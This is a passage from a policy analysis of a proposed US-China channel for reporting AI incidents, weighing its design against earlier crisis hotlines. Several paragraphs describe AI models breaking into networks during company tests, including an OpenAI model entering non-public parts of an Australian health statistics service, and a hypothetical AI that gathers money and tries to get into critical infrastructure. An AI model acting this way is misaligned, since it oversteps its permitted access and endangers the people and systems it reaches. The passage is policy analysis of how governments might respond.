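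IAPS, the think tank that also advised on unofficial AI meetings, has published the most specific plans. In July 2026 Karson and Koh proposed a voluntary channel for sharing facts about urgent AI incidents. The State Department could run the American side with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests frontier models. China's Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese side with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI models. The table matches the proposal's main features to failures of earlier channels and lists ways each feature could still fail.

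| Feature | Failure it should prevent | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies run the channel | China cancelled military talks after Pelosi's visit | Diplomats ran the cyber group, and China suspended that too |
| It covers only technical facts about incidents | China used the 2024 Geneva talks to protest against chip controls | Either side can still suspend it over something unrelated |
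| Officials use it regularly | The defence link is slow to set up and sat unused in two crises | Routine exchanges are an easy thing to cancel in protest |
| Notices are voluntary and commit nobody to anything | China has sought concessions for joining earlier channels | A government can stay quiet about an embarrassing incident |
| Notices don't say who is to blame | Public charges ended the cyber group | Prosecutors can still bring charges |

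The 2014 case poses the biggest problem for this design. China suspended the cyber group in response to charges that the Justice Department brought separately, not because of anything an American diplomat said in a meeting. If American prosecutors charged Chinese engineers with stealing a model, China could suspend the AI channel too, no matter how neutral its messages were.

In September, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposed building regular talks around the notices, on the model of the maritime agreement. Officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for notices and review incidents. Company representatives would join some of the working groups. A line that officials use only in emergencies depends on someone answering when relations are at their worst. Regular meetings give both sides talks they can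 resume, as they resumed the maritime talks in 2024.

Those meetings could also correct a problem in the July plan, which counts an event as an incident only if it endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The intrusions during company tests in 2026 would probably not have qualified. Karson and Koh do want regular exchanges outside emergencies, and small accidents would be good topics for them. Without that practice, the first officials to report a real emergency might never have sent a message before.

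#### Who will tell the governments?

The usual model for such a channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. Its staff work around the clock and exchange short, standard messages about arms control. But those messages concern weapons that the governments own. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) argues that the model is pointless for AI unless governments also regulate the companies, because some of the year's intrusions became known only when developers reported them voluntarily. A government can't warn Beijing about an incident that its companies haven't reported to it. Karson and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but would start building the channel anyway.

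Even a legal duty to report disease outbreaks may not ensure a prompt warning. Under international health rules in force since 2007, governments must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. In December 2019, the WHO's Beijing office learned of the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. China's government sent details on 3 January, after the WHO asked for them. Reports of AI incidents would be voluntary and would go to a rival, so officials would have even more reason to wait.

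China has volunteered some warnings. In September 2024 it told the United States that it was about to fire a long-range missile into the Pacific. But Beijing had planned that launch and was happy for the world to see it, whereas losing control of an AI agent would be unplanned.

### Is an AI incident a better reason to answer?

In some ways, China would have more reason to answer a call about an American AI agent loose in its networks than it had after the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade. When Clinton called then, the embassy had already been destroyed, and he had little to offer except regret. If an agent is still moving through Chinese networks, its developer can say which addresses it is using and switch it off, and ignoring the message could let the damage spread. The two governments also wouldn't be defending a principle, as the United States does when it insists on its right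 to fly near China, because nobody claims a right to let AI agents break into power companies.

The seatbelt argument could still apply. If American officials could report every intrusion as a test that went wrong, Chinese officials might understandably conclude that the channel gave the United States an excuse for carelessness. American officials could just as understandably suspect the same of Chinese notices. A channel would be easier to trust if notices included evidence that the sender was fixing the problem.

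Whether China answered would depend largely on who was calling and why. It took Milley's call in 2020, when it feared the United States and he was offering reassurance. It refused a call in 2023, when the Pentagon wanted to discuss a Chinese balloon that American forces had just shot down. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that China would read an American warning about an American AI agent and might well ignore an American demand to explain a Chinese AI agent.

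That is mildly encouraging, because the developers that disclosed intrusions during tests in 2026 were American. But the United States then has the harder job of reporting its own failures. China may have difficulty with open-weight models, because their developers may have nothing to report.

#### When the military uses the AI

The Chinese cargo ship case would be a poor fit for the channel. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported it. According to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to write the report that circulated in the military.

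If an American officer had called Beijing about the cargo while the aircraft were in the air, the officer might have had to reveal that the United States had intercepted Chinese communications. A Chinese denial would have proved little, since China would also have denied a real shipment. An American analyst caught the mistake by taking a second look. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that people were supervising the AI throughout, so a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions wouldn't have prevented the mistake either.

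IAPS would leave most such cases to other channels. Godek and Elmgren want the existing defence lines and talks to handle military AI in the physical world. That may be sensible, because including weapons would make it more tempting to suspend the civilian channel. But this division would leave some of the most dangerous incidents to the lines that failed in 2022 and 2023. An agent that entered a military network could be even more dangerous. Al-Sayed warns that some countries' nuclear command systems are entangled with other military systems, so an intrusion into one could look like an attack on the other.

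### What a first test would look like

The first incident to test whether channels stay open may be quite undramatic. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Something similar could easily happen to a provincial health office in China.

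OpenAI would have to tell the US government about the accident, and the government would send China a short message with the basic facts. A Chinese official would confirm that the message had arrived, even if nobody was allowed to say more. The channel would have worked if the warning came before newspapers reported the accident, China acknowledged it the same day, and neither government used it to accuse the other publicly. It would be even better if the next accident also led to a warning.

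Ruhl imagines harder tests. An American military drone might lose contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington might want to tell Beijing that whatever the drone did next was unintended. China would have reason to doubt this, because it objects to the drone being there at all. In another example, a laboratory in a third country trains an AI system that starts accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Neither government would be to blame and both would need help quickly, so an answer seems most likely in this case.

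Whether China responds to a message about an incident could depend as much on the timing as on how serious the incident is. China might acknowledge a message about a minor intrusion within an hour in a quiet month, but ignore the same message a week after an American arms sale to Taiwan. A single success during the current run of friendly summits would therefore be weak evidence that the channel would work when relations are worse.

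Outsiders might not hear about the channel's first test, since both governments are likely to keep the messages secret. But the governments could publish which offices run the channel and how often staff test it without revealing anything sensitive. If those tests continued through the next dispute over Taiwan, they would be better evidence of whether the channel stays open in a crisis than anything the two presidents have announced so far.
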